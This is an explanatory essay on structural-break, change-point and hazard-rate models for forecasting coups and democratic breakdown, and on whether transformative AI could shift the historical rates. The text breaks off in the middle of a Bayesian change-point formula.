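# Structural-break and regime-switching models of coups and democratic breakdown during an AI transition

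## Hazard rates and what it means for them to break

Structural-break and regime-switching models describe events whose underlying rate can change. Political scientists use them to ask whether there has been a lasting change in how often coups or democratic collapses happen. Transformative artificial intelligence (AI), meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, might cause such a change. A forecast that extends the historical rate into the future rules out this possibility.

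### From a count to a probability

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. The simplest estimate divides the number of events by the total time during which they could have happened. Suppose a researcher follows 50 democracies, each until it falls to a coup or the records stop, for a total of 1,000 country-years. If ten of them fall, the estimated hazard rate is 10/1,000, or 0.01 per country-year. A democracy that fell in its third year adds three country-years to the total and nothing after that, because it is no longer at risk.

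To turn a hazard rate λ into a probability over T years, cut the period into many short intervals. The country gets through each one with a probability of 1 minus λ times the interval's length. Multiply these together, let the intervals shrink, and the chance of getting through the whole period approaches exp(−λT). The probability of an event within T years is therefore

1 − exp(−λT).

With λ = 0.01, this gives 9.5 percent over ten years and 39 percent over fifty. If the hazard changes over time, the sum of the yearly hazards replaces λT. For example, five years at 0.01 followed by five at 0.04 add up to 0.25, which gives 22 percent.

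If the hazard per country stays the same, a world with twice as many independent states will have about twice as many coups, so a rising worldwide count may only reflect a longer list of countries. Dividing by the wrong denominator can also create a trend. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, points out that the number of pairs of countries grows with the square of the number of countries. Wars per pair will therefore decline as countries are added, even if wars keep occurring at a constant rate.

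### Coups, incumbent takeovers and democratic breakdown

A coup is an illegal, overt attempt by the military or other state elites to remove the sitting executive. Powell and Thyne (2011) chose this definition in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* after comparing 14 earlier sources. The target must be the chief executive, so a revolt by Nepalese police against their officers over food rations was a mutiny. The perpetrators must belong to the state whose leader they target, so the Tanzanian army's removal of Idi Amin from Uganda in 1979 does not count. They need not be soldiers, and the attempt need not be deadly. It must be overt, which excludes plots and rumours, since governments have reason to invent these when they want an excuse for repression. A coup succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, a threshold that Powell and Thyne admit is somewhat arbitrary.

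These rules for counting events matter because changing them changes the estimated hazard. Powell and Thyne checked 1,259 alleged coups one by one, and nearly two thirds did not meet their definition. In an August 2026 note, they told users to expect substantial revisions to the record.

The excluded events include 52 in which a leader already in office seized extra powers, which belong in a separate category. In an incumbent takeover, an elected leader ends democracy by undermining it to stay in power, most often by abolishing or manipulating elections. *The hunt for stable democracy* (Svolik 2014) gives Hitler's chancellorship as a prominent case and the tenures of Vladimir Putin and Hugo Chávez as more recent ones. Other names for this include "executive aggrandizement" and "autogolpe" (self-coup). *Incumbent takeovers* (Baturo and Tolstrup 2023) also covers power grabs by autocrats, but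 those don't end a democracy.

Democratic breakdown is the end of a democracy by coup, incumbent takeover or another route. Svolik counts 90 breakdowns between 1789 and 2008, including 55 coups and 27 incumbent takeovers. Of the other eight, six happened during civil wars and two during popular uprisings. Coups and breakdowns overlap only partly, because many coups replace one dictator with another and many attempts fail.

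Coups and incumbent takeovers, the two main routes to democratic breakdown, need separate hazard rates because their risks change differently as a democracy ages. Svolik's *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014) finds that after about two decades the yearly risk of a breakdown by coup falls from 1 in 33 to 1 in 200, which lowers the risk over ten years from 26 percent to 5 percent. It finds no comparable decline for takeovers. The causes also differ, with coups most likely in former military dictatorships and takeovers most likely in new democracies that are rich in natural resources or have presidential constitutions.

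Pooling coups and takeovers can completely hide a change in one of them, because the hazards of competing routes to the same outcome add up. Suppose the coup hazard in a group of ageing democracies falls from 0.03 to 0.005 while the takeover hazard doubles from 0.01 to 0.02 (the takeover numbers are invented). The combined hazard falls from 0.04 to 0.025, so an analyst who saw only the total would report an improvement and miss the rise in the takeover hazard.

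### Four things that look like a changed rate

A data-generating process is the real mechanism, with its parameters, that produces the events we record. We can't observe it directly, so a model is a guess at its form. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026) offer an unusually explicit guess for coups in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*. In their model, a coup attempt begins only if its potential participants would gain from overthrowing the government. Each of them then receives a noisy private signal of the government's strength and decides whether to join. The attempt succeeds if enough people join to match that strength. Attempts have become rarer over the decades, while their success rate has stayed comparatively stable. Counting coups can't tell us why because, as Baker and colleagues note, the pattern could reflect stronger governments, weaker incentives to rebel, different information,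 or new means of coordination.

A simpler form is enough to distinguish the things "the rate has changed" might mean. Many hazard models are roughly log λ = a + b·x, where λ is the hazard rate, x is a measured cause such as economic growth, and the parameters a and b set the baseline and how strongly the cause acts.

Coup attempts can cluster by chance even when the hazard rate is constant. Suppose attempts occur independently at an average of two a year. Any given year has only a 5 percent chance of five or more attempts, but over twenty years the chance of at least one such year is about two in three. The 5 percent figure therefore understates the role of chance when someone notices a bad year afterwards and looks for its cause, because they have picked that year out of twenty.

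Lulls can be misleading in the same way. Clauset took the 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003 and tested whether the "long peace" after the Second World War was evidence that the process generating wars had changed. Large wars, the top quarter by battle deaths, began about once every 6.2 years before 1940 and once every 12.8 years afterwards. He then kept the starting dates and reshuffled the sizes at random, so that any trend in size was due to chance. Of these simulated histories, 62 percent contained a stretch at least as quiet as the post-war one. The post-war pattern would have to last roughly another hundred years before it could be distinguished from chance. Clauset concludes that there may have been a change, but that it cannot have been dramatic. Coups are much more frequent than large wars, so a coup record of the same length contains more information, but a lull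 in coups can also arise by chance.

Nine coup attempts, six of them successful, took place within twelve months in 2021 and 2022. *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022) attributes the cluster to coincidence among countries that were already coup-prone. It also argues that post-Cold War norms against coups have eroded. The two claims are somewhat in tension, because eroding norms would change the process that produces coups.

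**A change in a measured cause.** The hazard changes while a and b stay the same. Svolik finds that both coups and takeovers are more likely in stagnating economies, so a slump should raise the hazard and a recovery should lower it. A change in the mix of countries can also move the average hazard. Using Svolik's figures, if a fifth of the world's democracies are young, with a hazard of 1 in 33 a year, and the rest are old, with a hazard of 1 in 200, the average is 1.0 percent a year. If a wave of new democracies raises the young share to half, the average rises to 1.8 percent, though the risk for a country of any given age hasn't changed. A model that includes each democracy's age accounts for this rise, but in a model without age it appears as an unexplained jump in a.

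In **gradual drift**, the parameters themselves change a little every year. A baseline hazard that shrinks by 3 percent a year halves in about 23 years, without a break at any particular date. Fitting a model with a single jump will still produce a break date, probably somewhere in the middle of the decline.

A **structural break** is a lasting change in the parameters of the data-generating process, over a period short enough to treat as a single date. Either the baseline hazard shifts, or a cause begins to act with a different strength, as it would if recessions stopped provoking coups. Data from before the break then give a biased estimate of the hazard after it, and adding more of that data makes the estimate more precise without reducing the bias.

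Whether a change in the hazard rate counts as a break or as the effect of a measured cause depends partly on what the analyst has measured. If events cluster by chance, the right forecast is the old rate. If a measured cause explains the change, the right forecast comes from the old model with new values of x. If the parameters have drifted or broken, the forecaster needs some account of how they have changed.

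### Change points, hidden states and updating

A change-point model assumes that the parameters are constant except for jumps at one or more unknown dates, called change points. It estimates the dates and sizes of the jumps from the data, along with the uncertainty in both.

A Markov-switching model instead assumes that the process moves among a few hidden states (unobserved conditions, each with its own hazard rate) and can return to a state it has left. The probability of moving depends on the current state and, in some versions, also on measured causes.

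Statisticians usually call a hidden state a "regime", but in research on coups that word also refers to a country's form of government. Here, "hidden state" means the statistical condition and "political regime" means the form of government. A country can keep the same political regime for decades while switching between a hidden state with a low coup hazard and one with a high coup hazard.

Both families of model often rely on Bayesian updating. The prior is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before taking account of certain data, and the posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

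Suppose an analyst expects two coup attempts a year worldwide if nothing has changed and four if the rate has doubled, and gives the doubling a prior of 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. If the next year brings five attempts, which is about 4.3 times as probable at the higher rate, the odds rise to 4.3 to 9 and the probability of a doubling rises to 32 percent. If the year after that brings only two attempts, the likelihood ratio is 0.54 and the probability falls to 21 percent. When events are this few, the result depends heavily on the prior, and an analyst who started at 1 percent instead of 10 would be at about 2 percent after the same two years.

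### Why AI raises the question

Past seizures of power needed many people to cooperate. Powell and Thyne recount that Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, failed to seize power in 1962 because he could not win support throughout the military. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) observes that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security apparatus. If AI could do some of that work, this constraint, present in every past case, would loosen, and hazard rates estimated from those cases might no longer apply.

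Searches of academic preprints and the wider web in October 2026 found no published model that estimates an AI-related break in the rate of coups or democratic breakdown. The closest work is by Baker and colleagues, who estimate a model of coups from data and then vary the gains from a coup, the strength of the government and the quality of information. AI might plausibly change these factors, but varying them does not estimate a break.

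Researchers have looked for AI-related breaks in other series. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) applies a standard test for multiple breaks to monthly unemployment risk in the United States, with occupations sorted into five groups by their exposure to language models. All five groups show a break in April 2020, when the pandemic began. Only the three most exposed groups show another, between April and June 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. Their risk then flattened or fell, so a break near an AI milestone can go in the opposite direction from the one many people would expect.

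*Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026), which models the link between AI innovation and public response, uses placebo months to check its test for structural breaks. For each month of 2022, it compares a single fit to the surrounding two years with separate fits before and after that month. Four of the months contained AI milestones, and the other eight served as placebos. February, a placebo, scored best. The month of ChatGPT's release ranked eleventh, although the estimated shift was largest that month. Without the placebos, ordinary variation might have been mistaken for a break.

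The closest analogue for rare political dangers comes from work on nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) starts with a hazard of 0.05 a year for covert breakout attempts and raises it to 0.20 once technology favours concealment over detection. In its scenario with transformative AI and no crash programme to improve detection, the accumulated hazard over ten years reaches 1.44, which corresponds to a probability of 76 percent (1 − e^(−1.44)). However, the paper assumes the fourfold increase in the annual hazard rather than estimating it from data.

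## Forecasting from a constant historical hazard

A constant-hazard forecast applies the historical hazard rate, or a model fitted to history, unchanged to the future. Hazards can still differ between countries and change over time. For example, if a model gives rich democracies a lower hazard than poor ones, a democracy's forecast hazard falls as it grows richer. But the model holds the relationship between income and hazard the same in the future as it was in the past.

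### From past events to a forecast

The forecaster first chooses a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the one in question to share its hazard. This choice can affect the forecast more than any later step. Skeptonomics' *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US*, a blog analysis, puts a new democracy's chance of becoming a dictatorship within ten years at about 25 percent, whereas every democracy aged 50 was still a democracy ten years later. For an old democracy, a class limited to other old democracies contains no failures, and widening it to all democracies adds many, but mostly from countries unlike the one in question.

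In the earlier example of ten breakdowns in 1,000 country-years, the 95 percent confidence interval around the rate of 0.01 runs from 0.0048 to 0.018 if breakdowns occur independently, so the projected ten-year risk could be from about 5 to 17 percent. This range accounts for chance variation but not for a change in the rate, and it is too narrow if breakdowns come in waves, as they have before. Brownlee and Miao (2022) estimate in *Why Democracies Survive* that the yearly risk was about two percentage points higher between the world wars.

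A Bayesian forecaster can use both the wide class and the narrow one. The usual tool is the gamma distribution, which describes the prior for the hazard rate λ with two numbers, α and β. Its density is proportional to λ^(α−1) · exp(−βλ), and its mean is α/β. The probability of seeing k events in n country-years is proportional to λ^k · exp(−nλ). Multiplying the two gives

λ^(α+k−1) · exp(−(β+n)λ),

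which is another gamma distribution, with α + k in place of α and β + n in place of β. The posterior mean is therefore (α + k)/(β + n), as if the forecaster had already seen α events in β country-years before looking at the data. Suppose the wide class suggests a rate of 0.01 and the forecaster gives it the weight of 100 country-years, so α = 1 and β = 100. The narrow class then supplies 500 country-years without a breakdown. The estimate falls to 1/600, or 0.0017 a year.

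Without a prior, the estimate from the narrow class would be 0/500, which would make breakdown impossible. It is more useful to calculate how high the hazard could be without making a record of no breakdowns surprising. The chance of no events in n country-years is exp(−λn). Setting this to 5 percent gives λ = 2.996/n, so the 95 percent upper bound is about 3/n. For 500 country-years, the bound is 0.006 a year, or a 5.8 percent chance of breakdown over ten years. With the prior above, the bound is 3/600, or 0.005 a year.

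A record without breakdowns is therefore weaker evidence of a low hazard than it seems. The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi wrote in 1997 that no democracy had ever been subverted in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. If their evidence had been 40 rich democracies followed for 25 years each, the upper bound on the hazard would be 0.003 a year, and at that rate the same 40 countries would be expected to have 2.4 breakdowns over the next twenty years. Turkey ceased to meet the minimum criteria for electoral democracy some time between 2016 and 2018, when by Brownlee and Miao's estimate it was 70 percent richer than Argentina had been. A single breakdown like this could have been a rare event that the earlier record was too short to contain, so it doesn't require a structural break to explain it.

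Skeptonomics makes a similar point about old democracies: none has broken down, but that record is compatible with a ten-year risk of up to 14 percent. It estimates each age separately, so a democracy aged 51 contributes nothing to the estimate for one aged 50. Pooling neighbouring ages would narrow the range but would require assuming that they share a hazard.

### Treisman's estimates

In *Is democracy in danger?*, Treisman (2021) replaces the single reference class with a survival model, which estimates how the hazard depends on a country's characteristics. He repeats the analysis with four datasets that define democracy differently. Polity scores countries from −10 to +10 and goes back to the early nineteenth century. Freedom House, an American non-governmental organisation, has rated countries since 1972. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) rates many separate elements of democracy, and the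 Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy (LIED) records which electoral thresholds each country meets.

His model is a Weibull model, in which the hazard after t years is

p · t^(p−1) · exp(b·x).

As before, x stands for the measured causes and b for their strengths. The causes include income per person, economic growth, previous years of democracy, earlier breakdowns, presidential government and how democratic the neighbouring countries are. The hazard falls with time if p is below 1 and rises if p is above 1.

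Across the four datasets, the estimates imply that doubling income per person cuts the hazard of breakdown by 20 to 35 percent, and that each extra percentage point of growth cuts it by 6 to 8 percent. Longer experience of democracy also lowers the hazard. An earlier breakdown multiplies it by about four in the Polity data but has almost no effect in the Freedom House data.

The income effect disappears when Treisman adds inequality, oil revenue and state capacity (a government's ability to administer its country). These measures exist for far fewer country-years, and state capacity correlates so closely with income (0.86) that the model can hardly separate their effects. He notes that a forecaster doesn't need to separate them. That is true as long as income and state capacity keep moving together, since either can then stand in for the other.

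To see whether recent breakdowns were unusual, he fitted a simpler model, using only income and state capacity, to data up to 1999. He then added up its estimated hazards for each democracy from 2000 to 2018. The table compares these totals with the breakdowns that occurred, and gives the fuller model's latest hazard for the United States.

| Dataset | What counts as a democracy | Predicted breakdowns, 2000–2018 | Actual | US hazard per year |
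|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polity | Score of 6 or more | 22 | 22 | 0.0004 |
| Freedom House | Rated "free" | 24 | 22 | 0.006 |
| V-Dem | Electoral or liberal democracy | 19 | 40 | 0.0007 |
| LIED | Competitive elections with universal suffrage | 30 | 31 | 0.0000002 |

Three of the four totals are very close. They support Treisman's argument that some backsliding was to be expected because the late twentieth-century wave of democratisation had brought in poorer countries with weaker states. In a hazard model, this means that the covariates x changed while the coefficients b stayed the same. But the test was easier than a real forecast because the model used countries' actual incomes after 1999.

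The forecast clearly misses the V-Dem total. If 19 breakdowns were the true expectation, chance would typically move the count by four or five, not by 21. Adding growth and measures of a democracy's fragility raises the prediction to 46, but Treisman reports this larger model as a response to the miss. A change in scoring could also explain the miss. *Global Challenges to Democracy* describes Little and Meng's (2024) argument that V-Dem's expert coders may have shifted their standards over time, which would look like a rise in the hazard in the data.

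The Polity estimate of the annual hazard for the United States is 1 in 2,500 (0.0004), far below that of any democracy that has failed. The lowest among those was 0.0021, for Greece in 1949. Germany's hazard in 1932 was 115 times the American one, and Chile's in 1972 was 234 times. The American economy would have to shrink by about 62 percent in a year for the estimated American hazard to reach Chile's level.

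Treisman warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously. When he drops the statistically insignificant variables, Germany's ratio falls to 62 and Chile's to 154. An earlier version of the estimates, published by the political science site Good Authority, gave 78 and 203. These differences matter little for the conclusion that the American risk was much lower than Weimar Germany's. The choice of dataset matters far more, since the Freedom House estimate is 30,000 times the LIED one. The LIED figure is hard to believe because it comes from a model with an implausibly strong effect of democratic experience. This is probably because experience and time at risk rise together, so the model can't separate their effects.

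Even the Polity figure depends heavily on the shape of the model. By the 3/n rule, getting an upper bound of 0.0004 from counting alone would require 7,500 country-years without a breakdown. The Polity model has only 3,656 observations, from democracies of every kind, including some that failed. Excluding foreign occupations, Treisman finds no breakdown in any dataset above an income of about $26,000 or after more than 52 years of democracy. The United States in 2018 had an income of $55,000 and, on Polity's coding, 218 years of democracy, so its estimated hazard comes from extending a curve well beyond the range in which democracies have failed.

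He also tested whether the models could identify the countries most at risk. His 20 highest-risk electoral democracies, based on information up to 2018, included four of the seven that V-Dem recorded as failing in 2019 and 2020. His 20 highest-risk liberal democracies included all four that lost that status. Morgan, Beger and Glynn had identified three of the seven and three of the four, using machine learning and about 450 variables. Eleven failures are too few to show that the simpler model is better, but the comparison suggests that the extra variables added little predictive accuracy.

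None of these tests can show that the relationships will last. Treisman acknowledges that his forecasts hold only "if current trends and mechanisms persist", and he offers them as a benchmark for a debate that otherwise relies on a few hand-picked analogies.

The Polity team's scores for the United States soon posed a problem for the benchmark. The team cut the score from 10 to 8 for 2016, to 7 in 2019 and to 5 in 2020, below its threshold for a democracy. Treisman rejects the coding as inconsistent. The team cited a purge of "disloyalists" from the administration as one of its reasons, but it had kept the country's rating for constraints on the executive at the maximum throughout the anti-communist investigations of 1947 to 1956, when the government dismissed about 2,700 federal workers and another 12,000 resigned.

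Such a coding is weaker evidence against the model if coders sometimes make mistakes. A breakdown in a given year is 125 times as probable at a hazard of 0.05 as at 0.0004. But suppose coders wrongly downgrade a country like this in one year out of a hundred (an invented figure). The probability of a recorded breakdown is then about 0.06 at the high hazard and 0.01 at the low one, where most recorded breakdowns would be mistakes. The likelihood ratio drops to about 6.

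### Why others put the risk higher

Protect Democracy's *Authoritarian Threat Index*, which draws on a panel of experts, gives a 19.2 percent likelihood of democratic breakdown in the United States within four years. That corresponds to a hazard of about 0.053 a year, roughly nine times Treisman's Freedom House estimate and 130 times his Polity estimate. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of breakdown. The experts can also consider what current leaders are doing, which a model based on income and history leaves out.

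Treisman doubts that much of this extra information has predictive value. He reanalysed a study by Claassen (2020) that linked falling public support for democracy to later declines in democratic quality. The link held among electoral democracies but was close to zero among liberal ones. Work on elite norms in Latin America had found that democracies broke down more often when leading political actors rejected democracy. That result vanished when he left out Argentina and Uruguay, where militaries with radical aims had favoured dictatorship. This is a fair objection to confident claims about norms, but it is not strong evidence that norms have no effect. Treisman also found no reliable measure of polarisation that covered enough countries and years, so his model omits it.

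Brownlee and Miao reach a similarly reassuring conclusion from 5,563 country-years between 1920 and 2019. They estimate that a typical electoral democracy of the early twenty-first century has a 60 percent chance of lasting twenty years at an income of $5,000 per person, 75 percent at $10,000 and 97 percent at $20,000. The annual hazard is therefore about 2.6 percent at the lowest of these incomes and 0.15 percent at the highest. They also find that the total hazard barely changed after 2000, although the yearly risk of a coup fell by 0.9 percentage points and that of an incumbent takeover rose by 0.6. Extrapolating from the past would therefore have worked well for the total hazard but not for either route separately.

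Democracy had not broken down by 2019 in 22 of the countries where Brownlee and Miao found substantial backsliding. *The Danger Is Real* (2022) objects that it was premature to count Hungary and the United States as survivors. A hazard model can handle cases whose outcome is still unknown, but only if countries in the middle of backsliding face the same future hazard as others like them. If erosion takes fifteen years to end a democracy, a study that stops after ten will record ten years without a breakdown.

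Hungary's classification also depends on where a dataset draws the line. Brownlee and Miao use LIED, in which Hungary remained a democracy. In Freedom House's and V-Dem's data, its democracy broke down in 2018, and it is the $26,000 record in Treisman's list. *The Value of “Tyrannophobia”* (2022) criticises Brownlee and Miao's account for not drawing the line between democracy and breakdown sharply enough. Kaufman (2025) complains more generally that reassuring studies of breakdown leave out a much larger number of backsliding episodes.

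In their rejoinder, *A Quiet Consensus* (2022), Brownlee and Miao observe that their critics generally agree with them about the endurance of wealthy democracies, so the disagreement is largely about whether past endurance is a guide to the present. *Questioning Backsliding* (2022) asks how recent changes in capitalism and party competition affect democratic resilience, which bears directly on the assumption that the mechanisms behind past endurance persist. Kaufman, in *Democratic Resilience in the United States*, calls the United States by far the wealthiest country to face a serious threat of breakdown. If he is right, no past case closely resembles it.

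*Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise*, an April 2026 essay, argues instead that historically grounded approaches and earlier theories of democratic stability would have highlighted the risk of backsliding, including in the United States. On that view, forecasters were using the wrong model of a process that had always carried this risk, and there need not have been a structural break.

### A model whose predictions got worse

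Forecasters have a longer record with political instability, a broader category that includes civil wars and abrupt losses of democracy. *A global model for forecasting political instability* (Goldstone et al., 2010) presents a model developed for the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the US government. The most important warning sign in the model is partial democracy with factionalism, in which rival groups use politics to favour their own members. The researchers ranked countries by predicted risk for 1995 to 2004 and found 85.7 percent of the onsets of instability in the top fifth. A random ranking would have put about 20 percent there.

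Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, tested the model on data from 2005 to 2014, and the figure was 35.3 percent. The model did only slightly better than a random ranking.

They also tracked the model's performance over time using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case in which instability began than to one in which it did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They calculated AUROC for successive ten-year windows and found that the model's ability to rank countries was not stable. It peaked in 1995 to 2004, the decade that Goldstone and colleagues had used for validation. A forecaster who saw only that test would have had good reason to trust the model and could not have known that the decade was exceptional.

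Chance is unlikely to explain the whole decline. The two percentages match 18 hits in 21 onsets and 6 in 17. If those were the counts, a drop this large would happen by chance only about once in 500 times, though comparing any period with the model's best decade exaggerates the fall somewhat. The Arab Uprisings, which began in autocracies and may have been harder for the model to predict, account for only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems when they replicated Chenoweth and Ulfelder's (2017) model of nonviolent uprisings and Hegre and colleagues' (2013) model of armed conflict. They conclude that the drivers of instability change over time.

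Misspecification, meaning that the model had the wrong form or lacked important causes from the start, could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model puts 90 percent of onsets in factional partial democracies into its top fifth, but only 20 percent of onsets elsewhere, because it lacks the causes that matter there. If nine in ten onsets occur in these partial democracies, its overall hit rate is 83 percent. If that share falls to three in ten, the hit rate falls to 41 percent, even though each cause still acts as before. The decline in three different models makes a single faulty specification a less likely explanation, but all three could lack the same cause. In either case the fitted model no longer works, but the remedy differs. If a cause is missing, the forecaster needs better variables and can perhaps use all the old data, whereas after a break some of the old data will mislead.

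AUROC also misses a break that changes every country's hazard by the same proportion, such as a doubling, because the ranking of countries stays the same. A constant-hazard forecast has to still rank countries correctly by risk, which AUROC tests, and still predict the right number of events, which Treisman's comparison of predicted and actual totals tests.

### The case for extrapolation

Despite this record, a constant hazard is a hard forecast to beat, partly because claims that the old patterns no longer apply have often been wrong. In 2013 observers thought Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, was likely to stay in office for life. By 2017 he had given up his plans for re-election, and in 2021 his successor handed power peacefully to the opposition. Brownlee and Miao cite Kurt Weyland's finding that only six of thirty populist leaders in Europe and the Americas suffocated democracy. The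 American Interest's *Resilient Democracies* (2018) also argues that the parallels with the 1920s and 1930s behind many warnings about Western democracies are mainly false.

This record deserves some weight, but nobody has compiled a full list of warnings and scored them, and the ones that proved wrong are easier to remember. A warning can also look mistaken because it led voters, courts or parties to resist a would-be autocrat, and the democracy survived as a result.

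A raw historical rate also has the advantage of simplicity, because the forecaster must choose little more than a reference class and a definition of the event. Someone who believes the rate has changed must also decide when, by how much and for which countries, and each decision is a chance to arrive at the answer they already favoured. This advantage shrinks as the model becomes more complex. Treisman's estimates for the United States differ greatly between datasets, even though he applies the same method to each.

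The strongest argument for forecasting from a constant historical hazard is statistical: a forecast's expected squared error is the square of its bias plus its variance, and a long history keeps the variance low. In the earlier example, the hazard of 0.01 was estimated from 1,000 country-years. If the true rate then rises, a forecaster could discard the old data and use only the first year after the change, which with 100 democracies supplies 100 country-years. That estimate is unbiased but so noisy that the old one still has the smaller expected error unless the true rate has risen to about 0.026, more than two and a half times its old level. After five years, with 500 country-years of new data, a rise to about 0.014 makes the new estimate better. Both calculations assume that the forecaster knows exactly when the rate changed.

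## Change-point models: estimating when a rate changed and by how much

Usually the forecaster doesn't know when the rate changed and has to estimate the date as well. For yearly counts of events such as coup attempts, the simplest change-point model starts from the Poisson distribution. If events occur independently at an average of λ a year, the probability of exactly y events in a year is

exp(−λ) · λ^y / y!

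where y! is 1 × 2 × … × y. The model sets the rate at λ0 up to and including year τ and at λ1 from the next year on. The likelihood is the probability of the whole series for given values of τ, λ0 and λ1. It is the product of the yearly probabilities, with λ0 in the first τ years and λ1 in the rest.

### One break in ten years of counts

In an invented series, a region has 6, 5, 7, 6, 5, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 2 coup attempts in ten successive years. For any break point τ, the rates that make the data most probable are the average annual counts before and after it. A break after year 5 gives rates of 5.8 attempts a year before it and 2.0 after it, whereas a single rate for the whole decade would be 3.9.

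Two rates always fit at least as well as one, so what matters is how much better they fit. The usual measure is the likelihood-ratio statistic, which is twice the difference between the logarithms of the two likelihoods:

LR(τ) = 2 · [S0 · ln λ0 + S1 · ln λ1 − S · ln λ].

S0 and S1 are the numbers of events before and after the break, S is their total and λ is the single rate. The terms in exp(−λ) cancel because the expected total over the decade is 39 events in both versions. With 29 events at a rate of 5.8 and 10 at a rate of 2.0, the statistic is 9.7, so the series is about 125 times as probable with two rates as with one. This comparison overstates the evidence for a break, because the analyst chose the date and both rates to fit the data.

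Repeating the calculation for the other possible dates shows how the data identify the break.

| Last year at the old rate | Rate before | Rate after | LR statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| 6 | 5.2 | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| 7 | 4.9 | 1.7 | 6.4 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| 9 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

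The estimated date is year 5, but years 4 and 6 are also plausible. The data are only 3.2 times as probable with a break after year 5 as with a break after year 4, and only 4.3 times as probable as with a break after year 6.

Real data can leave the date of a change uncertain even when the change is beyond doubt. The teaching slides *Gibbs sampler* (Lopes, 2014) list the yearly number of coal-mining disasters in Britain from 1851 to 1962, 191 in all. The formula above gives a break after 1891, with the average falling from 3.1 disasters a year to 0.9 and a statistic of 70. But the data are 0.77 times as probable with a break after 1890 as with one after 1891, and 0.36 times as probable with one after 1886. More decades of data at either end would make the estimates of the two rates more precise but would hardly narrow the date, because only the years near the break carry much information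 about its timing.

### Why searching for the date raises the threshold

If the analyst had picked year 5 in advance, say because a regional treaty against coups took effect then, they could compare the statistic with the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. If there were no break, it would exceed 3.84 about 5 percent of the time and 9.7 about once in 500 times.

But the analyst tried nine dates and kept the one with the largest statistic, which tends to be larger than the statistic for a date chosen beforehand. In a long series without a break, an analyst who searched the middle 70 percent of the dates and still used 3.84 as the cutoff would declare a break about 40 percent of the time.

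Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, corrects the thresholds for a test he had published ten years earlier. The analyst calculates the statistic at every permitted date, takes the largest value (the supremum, hence "sup test") and compares it with the distribution of such maximums when nothing has changed.

That distribution comes from the running total of events. After year 5 of the invented series there have been 29 events, whereas a constant rate would predict 19.5, so the excess is 9.5. If the rate really is constant, the excess wanders at random, but it must start and end at zero because the constant rate is itself the average of the whole series. In a long record such a path, suitably scaled, approaches a Brownian bridge, B(r), where r is the fraction of the record that has passed. The statistic at r then behaves like

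B(r)² / [r(1 − r)],

and the sup test uses the highest value along the path. For year 5, the matching calculation is 9.5² / (39 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 9.3, close to the exact 9.7.

Near the ends of the record r(1 − r) is almost zero, so a single odd year could produce a huge value. Analysts therefore exclude a share of the dates at each end, commonly 15 percent. With this trimming and one parameter that may change, Andrews's simulations put the 5 percent threshold at 8.68. *Another numerical method of finding critical values for the Andrews stability test* (Anatolyev and Kosenok, 2009) solves for the thresholds numerically and reports 8.86 for the 5 percent level and 12.40 for the 1 percent level. The statistic for the invented series exceeds the 5 percent threshold but not the 1 percent threshold. Its p-value, the probability of a statistic at least this large when there is no break, rises from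 about 0.2 percent to about 3.5 percent.

These thresholds assume a long record in which the break could fall almost anywhere. With only nine possible dates, the chance that at least one gives a statistic of 9.7 or more if the rate never changed is at most nine times the chance for a single date, or about 1.7 percent, so the sup test is too strict here. For a series this short, it is better to scatter 39 events at random over ten years, record the largest statistic, repeat this many thousands of times, and count how often it reaches 9.7.

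Trimming also keeps the standard test from detecting recent breaks. In yearly coup counts from 1950 to 2025, a 15 percent trim excludes every break after about 2014, including any that began with the recent advances in AI. Real-time monitoring, which tests each new observation as it arrives, is designed to find breaks at the end of a record.

A significant sup test doesn't establish that the change was sudden either, because the test has some power against any departure from constant parameters, including slow drift.

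### Several breaks

A long record may contain more than one break, and trying every combination of dates soon becomes impractical. Five breaks in 76 years of data can be placed in about 17 million ways. The econometricians Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron use a procedure that fits each possible unbroken stretch of years only once, which requires at most 2,926 fits. If the first 50 years are divided in the best way with two breaks, the years before the second break must themselves be divided in the best way with one break. The computer can therefore build the best division of the whole record from the best divisions of shorter opening periods. Bai and Perron's original version measures fit by the sum of squared errors, but the same method works with the Poisson likelihood.

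To choose the number of breaks, the analyst can start with one, test each resulting segment for another, and stop when no segment's statistic exceeds the threshold. The threshold has to rise with the number of segments because each additional test is another chance to find a false break. In the invented series, the largest statistic within either half is 0.4, so the search stops at one break.

### The Bayesian version

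Instead of a single best date, a Bayesian analysis gives every date a probability. It needs a prior for the date and one for each rate. Suppose the analyst considers the nine possible dates equally probable and gives each rate a gamma prior with α = 4 and β = 1, as if they had already seen four attempts in one year. The gamma prior makes it possible to average over all values of the two rates exactly, which leaves a formula for the date alone. With n years of data, the posterior probability of τ is proportional to

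Γ(α + S0) / (β + τ)^(α + S0) × Γ(α + S1) / (β + n − τ)^(α + S1),

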